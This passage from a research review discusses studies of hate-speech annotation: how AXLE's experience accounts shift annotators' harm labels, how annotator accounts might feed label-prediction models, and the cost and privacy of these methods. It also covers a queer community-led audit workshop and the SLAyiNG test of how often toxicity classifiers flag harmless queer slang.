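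The evidence that agreement fell is also weak. Alpha fell for religion and gender, which had 24 participants each, but rose slightly for immigration, which had 56. Entropy also tends to be lower in small samples, and the immigration control group had 20 people while the AXLE group had 36. By a standard approximation, this gap in sample size explains only about 0.02 of the 0.17 difference in entropy.

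The story is a third possible cause. Reading about a boycott of a bakery might lead a person to judge posts about religion more harshly. Harm ratings did rise most for posts about religion, from 2.53 to 3.33. The control group skipped the story, the conversation and the account, so the study can't show which of them mattered. Another control group could read the same story and then chat for as long about something neutral.

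More than half of the participants labelled posts about immigration, and the researchers were still adjusting the procedure while they collected those data. This imbalance doesn't explain the rise in harm ratings, because the published averages imply a rise of about a third of a point both for immigration and for the other two topics together.

The breakdown by topic raises a doubt about the proposed mechanism, however. If people see more harm because their experience feels relevant, resonance and harm ratings should rise together. For posts about immigration, resonance rose by only 0.10 while harm ratings rose by about a third of a point. For posts about gender, resonance rose by 0.74 and the average harm rating hardly changed. Munir and colleagues suggest that experience pushed people's ratings of the gender posts in opposite directions, which fits the wider spread of those ratings but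 doesn't explain the immigration result.

The size of the effect probably wouldn't carry over to ordinary moderation either. Munir and colleagues, who call their results an upper bound, wrote the posts to look harmless to outsiders but mean something different to people with relevant experience. One reads, "There's nothing wrong with wanting your hometown to stay recognizable." A hint can also influence answers most when posts are this ambiguous.

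AXLE seems to change how people label, and probably what they think about while labeling. It is unknown whether the new labels are closer to what people would say after careful thought. Munir and colleagues warn that someone could use a procedure like theirs to manufacture the labels they want. A company that preferred lenient labels could choose a story about someone fired for a harmless joke.

### Using the accounts

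Munir and colleagues suggest giving annotators' accounts to models that predict individual labels, much as earlier models used survey answers. They haven't trained such a model, and related results are mixed. These are the scores from *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*, the study of Reddit users' verdicts on personal disputes:

| Information about the user | F1 |
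|---|---|
| None | 56.0 |
| Statements about experience | 56.1 |
| Demographic statements | 58.6 |
| Five random comments | 58.1 |
| Five comments most similar to the dispute | 62.6 |

Statements about experience added almost nothing, but this was a poor test of the idea. The statements covered hobbies, possessions and work, which may have had nothing to do with the dispute. The researchers found the statements by matching phrases such as "I have", and a quarter of those they checked by hand were not clean examples. Similar comments did help, which suggests that relevance matters, though many of them may simply have contained the user's verdict on a similar dispute.

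A model could also learn from annotators' reasons by predicting an explanation along with each label. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) found that two annotators can give the same label for different reasons, and that linking the explanation closely to the predicted label represented those reasons better. The study covered only a few annotators, and the paper presents the result as indicative.

Like a rare demographic profile, a detailed account could let a model identify its author. Researchers could reduce this risk by coding the accounts into a few shared variables, such as whether the annotator has been a target of anti-Muslim abuse. They could then test the model on new annotators who gave the same answers. Such coding can be reliable. Two people independently judged whether explanations in the AXLE study drew on the writer's own position, and they agreed well (Cohen's kappa = 0.84).

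The variables would help an auditor too. A filter might agree with labels from women who have never suffered abuse for their religion much more often than with labels from women who have. An auditor who only compared women with men would miss this. The auditor would have to choose a few variables and recruit enough people who give each answer.

The accounts also have to be accurate. Munir and colleagues checked 12 of them against the conversations, and five contained at least one claim the conversation didn't support. Two of the 12 people also ended all ten of their explanations with the same sentence, which suggests they were just trying to complete the form. Using people's own answers, and letting them correct any summary, would be safer than training a classifier on a language model's account of their lives.

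#### Time and privacy

Reflexive annotating took 32 minutes on average for two texts. Workers received £9 an hour, so each text cost about £2.40, which is far too expensive for a dataset of 100,000 posts. A company could use the procedure only for a few hundred posts its annotators disagree on.

AXLE's main drawback is that it adds a fixed amount of time per annotator. Annotators using it typically spent 19 minutes on things other than labelling, compared with 8 in the control group. At the study's pay rates, the extra time costs about three Canadian dollars per person, which is little if that person labels 500 posts. Munir and colleagues suggest reusing an account across tasks on the same topic. They also project that AXLE would save time overall after about 48 posts, but this depends on a difference in labelling speed that could be due to chance.

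Annotators' accounts of their experience are harder to keep private than answers on a demographic form, where a company can merge rare answers. The detail that identifies someone may also be what makes their account useful. Removing names isn't enough to protect them. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) linked six of 24 redacted research interviews to specific publications, which in some cases identified the speaker. A company should therefore keep the full accounts private, publish only coded answers that many people share, and let annotators skip any question without losing pay.

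### Audits led by a community

In both AXLE and reflexive annotating, the researchers choose the texts and the question. The people affected might think the question itself is wrong. *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) describes a 90-minute workshop at EurIPS 2025, an AI conference, where 16 queer participants decided what counted as harm.

Four groups each examined one kind of system: a therapy chatbot for queer youth, a chatbot funded by personalized advertising, a filter for sexually explicit images, and the work of labelling toxic content. They had 30 minutes to fill in a worksheet with four types of harm:

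- *Content*: what the system produces, promotes or removes.
- *Conduct*: what behaviour it makes possible or normal.
- *Contact*: which connections between people it creates or breaks.
- *Contract*: what terms people have to accept.

For each harm, they also asked at which stage of development it began, from defining the problem to evaluating the finished system.

The group examining the image filter considered defining the problem the most important stage. They asked who had decided what "sexually explicit" means, and whose norms the definition reflects. People auditing error rates normally take the definition for granted. If annotators follow a rule that treats a drag performer's body as explicit, removing the picture counts as correct.

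The group examining annotation looked at harms to annotators. Queer annotators may spend their working day reading hatred of people like them. In countries that criminalize homosexuality, they can't safely explain to an employer why the work distresses them. These harms don't show up in measures of a classifier's accuracy, and they matter for any plan to ask such annotators for more personal information.

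The workshop is stronger evidence that the method is practical than that it finds more than an ordinary audit would. Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the method with an ordinary audit, and that their worksheet may have steered the groups towards similar answers. They also support many of the participants' points with published research, which makes the points more credible, but it is hard to tell which were new.

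The participants had technical backgrounds in AI and examined general types of system instead of actual products. The organizers collected no demographic information, so nobody can say whether the group included any queer people who were also Black or disabled. If it didn't, harms specific to those people could easily have gone unmentioned. A short optional form, or separate sessions for people who belong to several communities, would help.

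An auditor can then measure the harms that a workshop identifies. The participants worried about harmless queer expression being removed, and an auditor can use SLAyiNG to test text filters for this. When Veloso and colleagues ran two toxicity classifiers on their harmless sentences, one flagged 8% and the other 31%. Sentences containing reclaimed slurs had the highest scores, but some with drag slang such as "throw shade" and "drag family" also scored highly. Running the same test on harmless sentences without queer slang would show how much of the flagging is due to the slang and how much is due to the classifiers flagging too much in general.
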